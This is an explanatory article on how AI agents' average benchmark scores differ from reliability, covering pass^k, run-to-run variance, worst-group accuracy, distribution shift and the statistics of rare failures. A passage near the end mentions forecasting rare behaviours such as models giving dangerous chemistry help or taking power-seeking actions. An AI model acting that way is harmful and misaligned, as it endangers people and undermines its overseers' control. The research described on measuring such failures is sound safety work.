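# Reliability and average performance in AI systems: rare failures, calibration, distribution shift and what they show about generality

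## What is the difference between performing well on average and being reliable?

The mean success rate of an AI system, also called average accuracy, is the share of test tasks that it completes, averaged over tasks and repeated runs. Reliability is how consistently, robustly, predictably and harmlessly the system behaves. Suppose that two systems have the same mean success rate, each handling 90 of every 100 refund requests correctly. One always fails on the same ten kinds of request, so its owner can identify those kinds and give them to a person. The other fails on a random tenth of requests, so its owner can't tell in advance which ones a person should handle.

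Much of the recent work on reliability concerns agents, which are language models that take actions over many steps, for example with a browser, a database or a code editor. If an agent gets a refund rule wrong, it may not just state the rule incorrectly, as a chatbot would, but also pay out money by mistake.

### How a benchmark turns attempts into one number

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for judging success. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains the usual terms in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. Each attempt at a task is a trial, and the logic that scores it is a grader. Graders often check the outcome, meaning the state of the world after the trial, because an agent can write "Your flight has been booked" when the airline's database holds no reservation. In the guide's refund task, the graders check, among other things, that the agent verified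 the customer's identity, kept the refund within a limit and closed the ticket.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) describes averaging in two steps. The evaluator first runs each task *N* times, counts the successes *C*, and takes *C*/*N* as the pass rate for that task. The benchmark score is then the mean of these pass rates over all tasks. In the paper's worked example, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on a task that makes up three quarters of the workload and 80% of the time on a task that makes up the rest. The mean is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35, although the agent doesn't have a 35% chance of success on either task. If the proportions were swapped, the same agent would score 0.65.

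Using such a score to predict performance at work assumes, among other things, that future inputs will resemble the fixed set of test inputs. NIST's *New Report*, an announcement of 2026 guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the specific questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy even when the evidence is too weak to conclude that they differ in generalized accuracy.

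The reason is visible in the formula that Milletarì and Kundu derive for the uncertainty of a score as an estimate for the wider universe. With *M* tasks, the variance of the mean is

(τ² + average of ρ(1 − ρ)/*N*) / *M*

where ρ is the agent's true chance of success on a task and τ² is the variance of those chances from task to task. More attempts per task (a larger *N*) shrink only the second term. The first term shrinks only with more tasks. And the formula itself assumes that the benchmark's tasks are a random draw from the real workload; if they are not, no number of extra attempts repairs the mismatch.

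A plain average also counts every error the same. In the Princeton study *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) imagine two file-management agents that both get 80% of tasks right. When the first fails, it misnames a folder. The second has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive and overwritten a configuration file that engineers spend hours reconstructing. No practitioner would treat the two as interchangeable, despite their equal accuracy.

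Long before language models, designers of fault-tolerant computers distinguished benign failures from catastrophic ones. Rushby (1993) reports their definitions in *Critical System Properties*. A benign failure does about as much harm as normal operation does good, and a catastrophic failure does incommensurably more harm. "Catastrophic" in this sense does not mean a threat to humanity. A refund agent that sends one caller the card details of every other customer has failed catastrophically, but a pass/fail grader records this as one failed task.

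*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that most papers on agents run each task only once. The researchers ran several coding agents ten times each on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and collected 60,000 attempts. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs, while many papers announce improvements of two or three points. Setting the model's deliberate randomness to zero did not remove the variation, because rounding and the way servers group requests still differ between runs. Attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and these small differences grew into different solution strategies. One agent with a mean score of 34.4% solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% on all five.

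Scores on a single task can vary much more between runs. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, the model Qwen scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another. Another model, Doubao, scored 0.10 on all three of its runs, which is consistent but too low to be useful.

Not all agents vary this much between runs. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate a computer, one agent with a mean score of 87.2% fully solved 42 of 50 tasks in all five runs and six tasks in none, so its results varied on only two tasks. The term ρ(1 − ρ) above explains the difference, because it is largest when the agent has an even chance on a task and zero when the agent always or never succeeds. Bjarnason and colleagues tested open-weight models with mean scores between roughly 16% and 64%, which leave room for more tasks where success is uncertain.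 A single run is therefore a decent measure of only some agents, and an evaluator has to repeat the tasks to learn which ones.

### The four parts of reliability

In engineering, reliability has long meant the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, want to keep this form of definition for AI. They argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence that covers both, and that a benchmark average measures only capability.

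Rabanser and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet apply the classical formula to agents. An agent may reach the right outcome by an unsafe route, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. Nobody can list in advance the web pages, tools and instructions it will encounter, and the software around it keeps changing. Instead, they measure four kinds of behaviour that recur, under various names, in the safety standards of aviation, nuclear power, cars and process control. Pan and colleagues adopt the same four, so the disagreement is mostly about how soon the formal definition can be applied. An airline's refund agent illustrates each kind of behaviour.

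*Consistency* is whether repeated runs of the same task give the same result. An agent that approves a refund on three of five identical requests and denies it on the other two is inconsistent, so two customers with the same case can get different answers.

*Robustness* is how well performance holds when inputs or working conditions change. The agent should reach the same decision when a customer rephrases the request, when the flight database changes its date format, or when a lookup times out and has to be retried. If its performance does decline as conditions get harder, it should decline gradually.

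*Predictability* is whether people can know beforehand when the system is likely to fail. If the agent reports low confidence on the claims it would get wrong, the airline can send those claims to its staff.

*Bounded severity* is a limit on how bad a failure can get. A rule that a supervisor must approve any refund above $500 keeps the worst payment error small, if the agent obeys it. Rabanser and colleagues call this part of reliability "safety", in a narrow sense that excludes questions about an AI system's values. They leave it out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still average well. Aviation regulators set a separate target for catastrophic failures, one per billion flight hours.

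In *New Paper*, a blog post on the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write that accuracy concerns how often a system fails, while reliability concerns what its failures are like. They compare this to the way we call a coworker reliable partly for admitting doubt and for making mistakes that others can fix.

A system that never fails is automatically consistent, so the distinction between average performance and reliability disappears at perfect accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues grant this but answer that current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. Below that level, a system can perform well on average without being reliable, and a modest system can be highly reliable within the narrow range of work it handles. Increasing one part of reliability, such as consistency, also doesn't always make a system better. A brainstorming tool that returned the same ideas each time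 would score high on consistency but serve its purpose badly.

### Distribution shift

Robustness matters because the world rarely stays as it was during testing. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system had in training or testing and the inputs it receives in use. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) compares three common kinds of shift, distinguished by which probabilities involving an input *x* and its right answer *y* change.

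| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs, P(*x*) | The right answer for a given input, P(*y* given *x*) | Customers begin to dictate their claims by voice |
| Label shift | The mix of classes, P(*y*) | What each class looks like, P(*x* given *y*) | A storm grounds flights, and valid claims become far more common |
| Concept shift | The right answer for a given input, P(*y* given *x*) | The inputs, P(*x*) | The airline rewrites its refund policy |

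The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an everyday example of each kind of shift. In the first, a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs is given cartoons, so the inputs have changed. In the second, a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same, so the mix of classes has changed. The example of concept shift is the names of soft drinks, which vary across the United States, so the right word for the same drink depends on where the speaker lives.

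Distribution shift can arise before a system is deployed. The chapter describes a startup its authors advised, which was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly, but the groups also differed in age, hormone levels, diet and many other ways that were unrelated to the disease and would be absent among real patients.

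No learning method can guard against every possible distribution shift. If the labels "cat" and "dog" were swapped while the pictures stayed the same, nothing in the new pictures would reveal the change. Every claim that a system is robust therefore depends on an assumption about which changes will occur.

### Calibration and recovery

A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence should be right. An airline that lets its agent act alone above some confidence level relies on this match. If claims marked "90% sure" are right only half the time, a threshold of 90% will let the agent act on many wrong claims. A system can also decline to answer or hand the case to a person, which Pan and colleagues count as reliable behaviour when the system lacks support for a conclusion.

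Recovery is what a system does after something has gone wrong. Rushby describes a chain in which a fault, such as a bug or a broken part, damages a system's internal state. He calls this damage an error. It can go unnoticed until it affects the service, and the system has failed only at that point. Before then, there is time to detect and repair the error or return to an earlier, sound state. For example, a refund agent that types the wrong amount, notices the mismatch with the ticket price and corrects it before payment has made an error without failing. For this reason, Pan and colleagues add recoverability to the four parts, at least for systems that act on the world or keep a memory.

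### Why reliability enters arguments about generality

Generality is the breadth of tasks and situations, including new ones, in which a system is competent, though definitions differ. It is connected to reliability because a general system should cope with unfamiliar inputs. When a system with excellent average scores fails on one, the failure looks like evidence that its competence is narrower than the scores suggested. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan make a related but weaker claim, presenting their work as elaborating on one of six barriers to artificial general intelligence from a report by the UK's AI Security Institute.

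Researchers disagree about whether strong test performance shows general intelligence. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, that current systems already have human-level intelligence. According to Johnson's summary for the University of California, they judge machines as people judge one another, by accumulating evidence, first from conversation and then from expert work such as winning olympiad medals and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. They consider leading language models to have passed both levels. Marcus replies in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on benchmarks does not entail general intelligence, because a benchmark covers specific abilities under controlled conditions.

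When a system fails on an unfamiliar input, the failure alone does not show whether the system lacks the ability or has it but applies it unreliably.

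## How can a high average hide serious failures?

Two systems can both average 90% on a benchmark of 100 tasks yet differ in the same way as the two refund systems described earlier. System A solves 90 of the tasks every time and never solves the other 10, while System B has a 90% chance of solving each task.

Two other measures tell them apart. The first, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), is the chance that all *k* attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over tasks. The second, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of the *k* attempts succeeds. With eight attempts per task:

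| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | 90% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 90% | 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% |
| pass@8 | 90% | 1 − 0.1⁸ ≈ 100% |

B is better for anyone who can check answers easily. A programmer with automated tests can rerun B until the tests pass, with a 99% chance of success within two attempts. Rerunning A doesn't help on the ten tasks it always fails. A is better for an airline's refund agent, where a wrong payment may leave the account before anyone checks it. Staff can take over the ten kinds of request that A can't handle.

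The pass^8 score measures how often a system succeeds on all eight attempts at the same task, not how often it serves eight customers in a row correctly. If eight customers bring eight tasks picked at random, either system has about a 43% chance of serving all of them correctly. A has an advantage only when the same tasks recur and somebody has learned which ones it fails.

The choice of measure can also change how models rank. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of reasoning about laboratory protocols, reports the best score among *k* answers as well as the mean, because a scientist can compare several answers before acting on one. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 were statistically tied on a single answer, but Kimi K3 was clearly ahead on the best of ten. The best-of-ten score is an upper bound, since a scientist may not recognise the best answer.

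Real agents can come surprisingly close to the two invented systems. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave agents 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. Two of the agents had almost the same mean:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | 58.3% | 57.4% |
| Tasks solved in all 20 runs | 231 | 68 |
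| Tasks solved in some runs | 129 | 408 |
| Tasks never solved | 147 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra resembles System A and Kimi-K3 resembles System B. Most of the 147 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never solved aren't broken, because Kimi-K3 solved at least 116 of them at least once. But some of the variation between runs comes from outside the agents. A simulated customer words its replies differently each time, and Li and colleagues count server errors as failures.

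Kimi-K3 showed the same tendency on *E-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-step tool use. It led GPT-5.5 by nearly five points on pass@3 but by only about one point on pass^3.

### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

An evaluator never sees the true chance of success on a task, only *c* successes in *n* runs. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k for work such as customer service and gave unbiased estimators of both measures, meaning estimators that are right on average over many evaluations. For one task they are

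pass^k = (*c* choose *k*) / (*n* choose *k*)

pass@k = 1 − (*n* − *c* choose *k*) / (*n* choose *k*)

where (*n* choose *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* of the *n* runs. The first formula gives the share of picks that contain only successes, and the second gives the share that contain at least one. The evaluator then averages over tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs and *k* is 2. There are 28 possible pairs of runs. Both runs succeed in 15 of them, so pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. Both fail in only one pair, so pass@2 is 27/28, or 96%.

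Putting the observed success rate straight into the definitions overestimates pass^k and underestimates pass@k on average. With an observed rate of 75% and *k* = 2, this gives 0.75² = 56% for pass^k and 1 − 0.25² = 94% for pass@k. The calculation amounts to drawing runs with replacement, so the same run can count twice. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's Codex model, reports that the underestimate of pass@k does not fully disappear even when *n* is more than five times *k*.

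The unbiased estimator of pass^k also has a drawback: it is zero for any task with fewer than *k* successes, so it can't distinguish between agents on hard tasks. This is why Li and colleagues chose the shortcut. The shortcut gives Kimi-K3 a pass^20 of 17.6%, while the unbiased estimate from the same runs is 13.4% (68/507).

### Why the mean alone can't give pass^k

Repeated runs cost money, and it would be convenient to take the mean success rate and raise it to the power *k*. That works for System B but not for System A, whose pass^8 is 90% and not 43%. The difference comes from how much success varies between tasks. For *k* = 2 the relation is exact. If ρ is the chance of success on a task, then

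average of ρ² = (average of ρ)² + variance of ρ

B has the same chance on every task, so the variance is zero and pass^2 is 0.81. A's chances are all 1 or 0, so the variance is 0.09 and pass^2 is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. For larger *k*, the gap between pass^k and the average chance raised to the power *k* is not simply the variance, but it is still never negative, because the curve ρ^k bends upwards and the average of its values is therefore at least as high as its value at the average.

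Intuitively, a first success is evidence that the system can do the task, which makes a second success more likely. A first failure is likewise evidence that the task is hard, so later attempts are also more likely to fail, and pass@k is lower than you would expect from the mean.

That second effect can be large. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) tested small language models many times on each of 128 maths problems. It measured how far they fell short of certain success by the negative logarithm of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. On any one problem, this shortfall shrank exponentially as attempts increased. When the success rates were first averaged over all the problems, it shrank much more slowly, as a power law, because problems with a tiny chance of success made up most of the remaining shortfall.

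### From τ-bench to current agents

In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer with a request, and the agent has to fulfill the request while following a written policy and using tools that change a database. Grading compares the final database with the one correct outcome and checks that the customer received any information they needed. The benchmark had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The customer's words vary from run to run while the request stays the same, so pass^k measures whether the agent handles ordinary variation in conversation.

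The best agent in 2024, built on gpt-4o, had a mean success rate of 61.2% on retail tasks and 35.2% on airline tasks. Its pass^8 on retail, the rate at which it solved a task in all eight trials, was below 25%. Yao and colleagues present this as a sign of serious inconsistency, and it is. But an agent with a 61.2% chance of success on every task would have a pass^8 of only about 2% (0.612⁸). This agent did far better, so there must have been tasks that it solved nearly every time.

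Scores have risen since then. Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a leaderboard that omits tasks with faulty answer keys, lists its most consistent agent at 83.1%. The 2024 task set included those tasks, but removing them is unlikely to explain all of the rise from 35.2%. Newer versions of the benchmark are harder. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) added a banking domain in which the agent has to find the rules, and some of its tools, in about 700 documents. GPT-5.2 had the best mean score, 25.5%, and no agent exceeded 13.4% on pass^4.

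Software work shows a similar mixture of certain and uncertain tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page where the evaluation organisation tracks leading agents, breaks down GPT-5's results on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% time horizon, the task length at which METR predicts success half the time, was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but at most the third with mixed results had even odds of success on each attempt.

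An agent that succeeds on every test run of a task may still fail at it sometimes. METR normally launches six runs per task, and an agent with a 90% chance of success on each run would complete all six 53% of the time. Milletarì and Kundu point out that the usual estimate of the standard error is zero when every run succeeds, although the true chance of success may still be below 100%.

Pass@k and pass^k can also show what kind of improvement raised the mean. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after reinforcement learning, using the 507 business tasks. The mean rose in all five domains, but pass@20 hardly changed, so the training seems mainly to have made the model more dependable on tasks it could already do sometimes. In the banking-support domain, the mean rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, yet the observed success rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks. Some of those falls will be due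 to chance, but where the fall is real, a customer with that task would be worse off after the upgrade despite the higher mean.

### Unequal costs and unequal groups

Three further measures take account of how serious errors are and whom they affect, which a mean success rate ignores. Expected loss multiplies the loss from each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Worst-group accuracy is the success rate in the group of cases where it is lowest. Conditional value at risk, a measure used in finance, is the mean loss in the worst few per cent of cases.

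Suppose an airline tries two refund agents, C and D, on the same 1,000 requests. Customers typed 900 of them and dictated 100.

| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | 95% | 92% |
| Typed requests handled correctly | 890 of 900 (98.9%) | 832 of 900 (92.4%) |
| Dictated requests handled correctly | 60 of 100 (60%) | 88 of 100 (88%) |
| Cost of the errors | 49 at $10 and one at $910 | 80 at $20 |
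| Expected loss per request | $1.40 | $1.60 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 60% | 88% |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 1% | $100 | $20 |

C has a higher mean success rate and a lower expected loss than D. But it fails 40% of the people who dictate, and its ten costliest requests lose an average of (910 + 9 × 10)/10 = $100 each, five times as much as D's. Expected loss accounts for costs, but it is still an average, so many small losses can hide a large one. If C's worst error had cost $5,000, its expected loss would have been $5.49, which is higher than D's.

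An average can hide a serious failure if the evaluator gives that failure too little weight. In Princeton's *Methodology*, which accompanies the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, a language model grades each broken rule as low, medium or high severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The risk score is the probability of a violation multiplied by its mean severity. An agent with four low-severity violations in 100 tasks therefore gets the same score as an agent with one high-severity violation. That four-to-one ratio is far too small if the high-severity violation is deleting a customer database.

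Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, showed how far accuracy on the worst group can fall below a good average. They made one dataset, Waterbirds, by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds, so that most waterbirds appeared over water and most landbirds over land. A classifier could do well by using the background. Standard training, which minimises the average error on the training examples, gave 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. On MultiNLI, where the model classifies whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, they were 82.5% and 65.7%.

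The average stays high because the groups a model fails on can be tiny. Waterbirds on land made up 56 of the 4,795 training images, or 1.2%. A model can get 40% of a group that size wrong and lose only about half a percentage point of average accuracy.

Sagawa and colleagues then trained networks to minimise the error of the worst group instead. On CelebA this alone changed nothing, because the networks already fitted nearly every training example in every group, and the failures appeared only on new images. Once they added a strong penalty that kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, worst-group accuracy reached 86.7%, with an average of 93.5%. Standard training with a strong penalty gave a better average, 95.8%, but a worst-group accuracy of 37.8%. A team that chose between these two models by their averages would lose 49 points in the worst group to gain 2.3 overall.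 *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) also reports that standard training has the best average and the lowest worst-group accuracy of the methods it compares on image datasets.

Agents also have weak groups. In the study by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 68.6% of attempts at retail tasks but only 8.3% of those at car-insurance tasks. Among the stronger agents, Claude Opus 5 had the best mean, 66.5%, but scored 50.0% on hotel bookings, while GPT-5.6-sol averaged 61.9% and scored above 57% in every domain. The comparison between these two agents is less certain, because each domain score has a standard error of about four points and the lowest of five noisy scores tends to be low partly by chance. Worst-group accuracy also covers only the groups that someone thought to define. If the airline had not recorded which requests were dictated, this measure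 would not have revealed C's weakness.

Conditional value at risk can be calculated without dividing the cases into groups, but it depends heavily on a few observations. C's figure of $100 comes almost entirely from one error. If that error had not occurred during the test, the figure would have been $10, and C would have looked safer than D.

### When the average is the right measure

The average is still a useful measure. Rabanser and colleagues criticise the reliance on it but grant that it gives developers a clean target to optimise. Milletarì and Kundu call single-attempt success a central measure of practical performance, because users want an agent to finish the task without being asked again.

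An average also takes fewer runs to measure. One run per task gives an unbiased estimate of the mean, while the unbiased estimator of pass^8 needs at least eight. Li and colleagues ran 507 tasks 20 times each, which came to 10,140 attempts per agent. Very high reliability is even harder to measure. METR does not report a 99% time horizon because an accurate estimate would require many more tasks and would be more sensitive to broken ones.

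An average is also easier to compare. Two evaluators with the same tasks and grader will compute the same kind of number, whereas a tail measure requires them to agree on *k*, the groups, the costs or how much of the tail to include. For example, widening the tail from the worst 1% of requests to the worst 5% lowers C's figure from $100 to $28, while D's stays at $20.

Sometimes the average is what matters. If errors are small, independent and correctable, they add up to a predictable cost. D makes about 80 errors per 1,000 requests, and each costs $20. If the errors are independent, the total will fall between roughly $1,260 and $1,940 in about 95% of batches of that size, and the airline can budget for that. A large airline could reasonably prefer C, too, since it can absorb an occasional loss of $910 and would save 20 cents per request. Independence is the easiest condition to overlook.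 If D's errors all come from one misread rule, D could issue hundreds of wrong refunds on a day when that rule applies to most customers.

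## How rare must failures be, and how much testing would show it?

Engineers in several fields limit how often a dangerous failure may happen, based on how much harm it would do. In aviation, the limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, this comes from an objective of less than one accident per 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. A large aircraft has roughly 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each gets a hundredth of the total, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

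A billion hours is more than 100,000 years, but a target that long does not seem excessive for a fleet of aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a system that just meets the target has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft also carries many such systems.

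IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For systems that act only when called on, such as the emergency shutdown of a reactor, the standard limits the chance of failure per demand. For systems that work continuously, it limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour. Engineers Ireland's *safety integrity levels an overview of system design risk analysis* gives the range for the strictest level, SIL 4, as one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands, or one dangerous failure in 100 million to one billion hours of continuous operation.

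An airline's refund agent doesn't need to be nearly this reliable at avoiding ordinary mistakes. But the airline might well want it to send out another customer's card details in fewer than one in 10,000 conversations, and would then have to find out whether the agent meets that limit.

### The rule of three

Suppose a tester runs an agent *n* times and it never fails. If its true chance of failure on each run is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester can ask how large *p* could be before a clean record becomes surprising, say less than 5% likely:

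(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0

By the rule of three, after *n* independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The bound is the value of *p* that solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, and for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. An agent with 300 clean runs has therefore shown only that its failure rate is probably below 1%. An agent that fails 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, and at 10,000 requests a day it would fail about 100 times daily.

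A single failure during the test raises the bound on the failure rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester would need about 474 runs to support the same claim that the rate is below 1%.

The runs also have to be independent and resemble the real work. Ten runs on each of 30 tasks make 300 runs, but if an agent always passes or always fails a given task, as System A does, repeat runs add no information. If such an agent passes all 30 tasks, the results support only the claim that its failure rate on new tasks is below about 10%.

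The table applies the rule to the upper limit of each safety level. The years are for one copy of the system running day and night.

| Target | Limit per demand | Clean demands needed | Limit per hour | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million (3,400 years) |
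| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million (34,000 years) |
| Aviation, catastrophic | – | – | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion (340,000 years) |

An evaluator can manage the per-demand column for many software agents, at a price. Most of the per-hour column is out of reach.

### Why testing alone can't establish ultra-high reliability

Two 1993 papers turned this arithmetic into a general argument about software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a flight system whose probability of failing on a ten-hour flight must be no more than 10⁻⁹. Its mean time to failure would be about 10 billion hours. Testing one copy would take 1.1 million years on average to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

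Developers fix each bug as it appears, and a statistical model can extrapolate from the improvement so far. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data for a small program whose failure rate per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. A flight control system that reads ten inputs a second would need a failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend held perfectly, the developers would reach that rate after removing 23 bugs, but the last bug would take about 340,000 years to appear.

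The most common bugs appear first. Each later one takes longer to find, and removing it improves reliability less. In Littlewood and Strigini's test data from a command and control system, a twelvefold increase in total testing time raised the estimated mean time to failure less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and they see no way to rule that out except by running the repaired program for a long time.

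They also calculate that someone with no prior opinion about a system, after seeing it run for *t* hours without a failure, should give it even odds of running another *t* hours without one. After a thousand hours without a failure, the system therefore has a 50% chance of surviving the next thousand and a one in eleven chance of surviving the next ten thousand. To justify claiming reliability over a much longer period than the test covered, someone must already have had good reason to trust the system.

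Littlewood and Strigini look for such reasons and find each of them too weak. The developer may have a good record, but even after ten successes in ten projects, the next one has about a one in twelve chance of falling short. Engineers can run several independently written programs and let them vote, but an input that makes one program fail is often hard for the others too. A mathematical proof covers a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Together, these kinds of evidence support a stronger claim than testing alone, but not one strong enough for the strictest targets.

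This argument doesn't rule out ultra-reliable software. It is about what anyone can know about software's reliability before it has been used widely for years. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990, but people learned this by operating a great many switches for years.

Some systems can be tested much faster than they would run in use. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives only one input a day and a laboratory can test an input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure at the same 10⁻⁹ level drops to 1.3 years. They set such systems aside because flight control does not work this way. Many software agents are closer to the one-input-a-day system, since a developer can simulate a year of refund requests in much less than a year.

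In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a newsletter article looking back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. They reject the idea, which others had read into the earlier paper, that no claim is possible beyond a fixed limit such as 10⁻⁴. But they warn that the weak point in a long simulated test becomes possible errors in the simulation or in the program that judges the answers.

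### Wrong answer keys

Benchmarks for language models have this weakness even at much lower levels of reliability. Princeton researchers cleaning τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark described earlier, dropped 24 of its 50 airline tasks as faulty. If all 24 answer keys marked correct behaviour as wrong, a perfect agent would score 52%. A faulty key can also let a wrong action pass. Either way, we can't tell from the original score whether an agent fails on 5% of requests or 0.1%.

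Much smaller error rates in a benchmark's answer key cause similar problems when systems rarely fail. Suppose the key marks right answers as wrong on 2% of questions. A system that fails on one question in 1,000 will appear to fail on 2.1% of them, and about 19 of every 20 recorded failures will be caused by errors in the key. A system that fails ten times as often will appear to fail on 3.0%. On a test of 500 questions, that is a difference of four or five recorded failures, which chance could easily produce.

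Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, corrected or removed wrong and ambiguous questions in fifteen popular benchmarks. When a benchmark has many bad questions, developers can easily blame them for the last few per cent of failures and not investigate further. On the cleaned versions, the leading models of the time still made genuine mistakes, including some on elementary-school word problems. Some of the mistakes followed a pattern. For example, certain models tended to name the first of two events when asked which came second. Developers can look for the cause of a pattern like this, but only after removing the failures caused by bad questions.

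Cleaning a benchmark makes it smaller, which limits what a perfect score can show. An agent that passed all 26 remaining τ-bench airline tasks would have shown only that its failure rate on similar tasks is probably below 11%.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

A pass/fail test doesn't record near misses. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of giving dangerous instructions in reply to a query. A tester who sends the query once will almost certainly see a safe answer. But a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the tester can sometimes calculate the chance of a dangerous answer without waiting for one to appear.

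Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to forecast what will happen over far more queries than were tested. They first estimate the probability that each sampled query produces the unwanted behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny, so the researchers concentrate on the largest. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records, predicts how the largest value in a sample grows with its size. After a suitable transformation, the riskiest queries fall close to a straight line, which the researchers extend to estimate how risky the worst query would be among, for example, a million queries instead of a thousand.

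Their forecasts worked across up to three orders of magnitude, for behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry and taking power-seeking actions. In tests on dangerous information, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured risk. This is precise enough to distinguish a problem that will appear in the first week from one that may never appear, but not to certify a limit of 10⁻⁹.

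The method assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as those in the sample. It will miss failures triggered by something absent from the sample, such as a rare phrase that causes behaviour the model otherwise never comes close to. It also doesn't protect against someone who searches for bad inputs.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested another approach, importance sampling. The tester oversamples inputs that are likely to cause the failure, then weights the results to correct for this. If one input in a million causes the failure, a tester could choose test inputs so that half of them cause it. Each of those inputs then counts for 0.000001/0.5 = 0.000002 of a normal input, so the weighted average matches the true failure rate of one in a million.

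The researchers used small language models of one to four layers and treated the choice of a particular next word as the rare event. They took about four billion samples to establish its true probability, which was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then gave each estimation method only about 65,000 samples. With so few, ordinary sampling usually produces no instance of the event, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one in 22,000, well above any of the true values. Importance sampling gave the best estimates. Fitting a curve to the model's internal activity and extrapolating from it came second, and both beat ordinary sampling.

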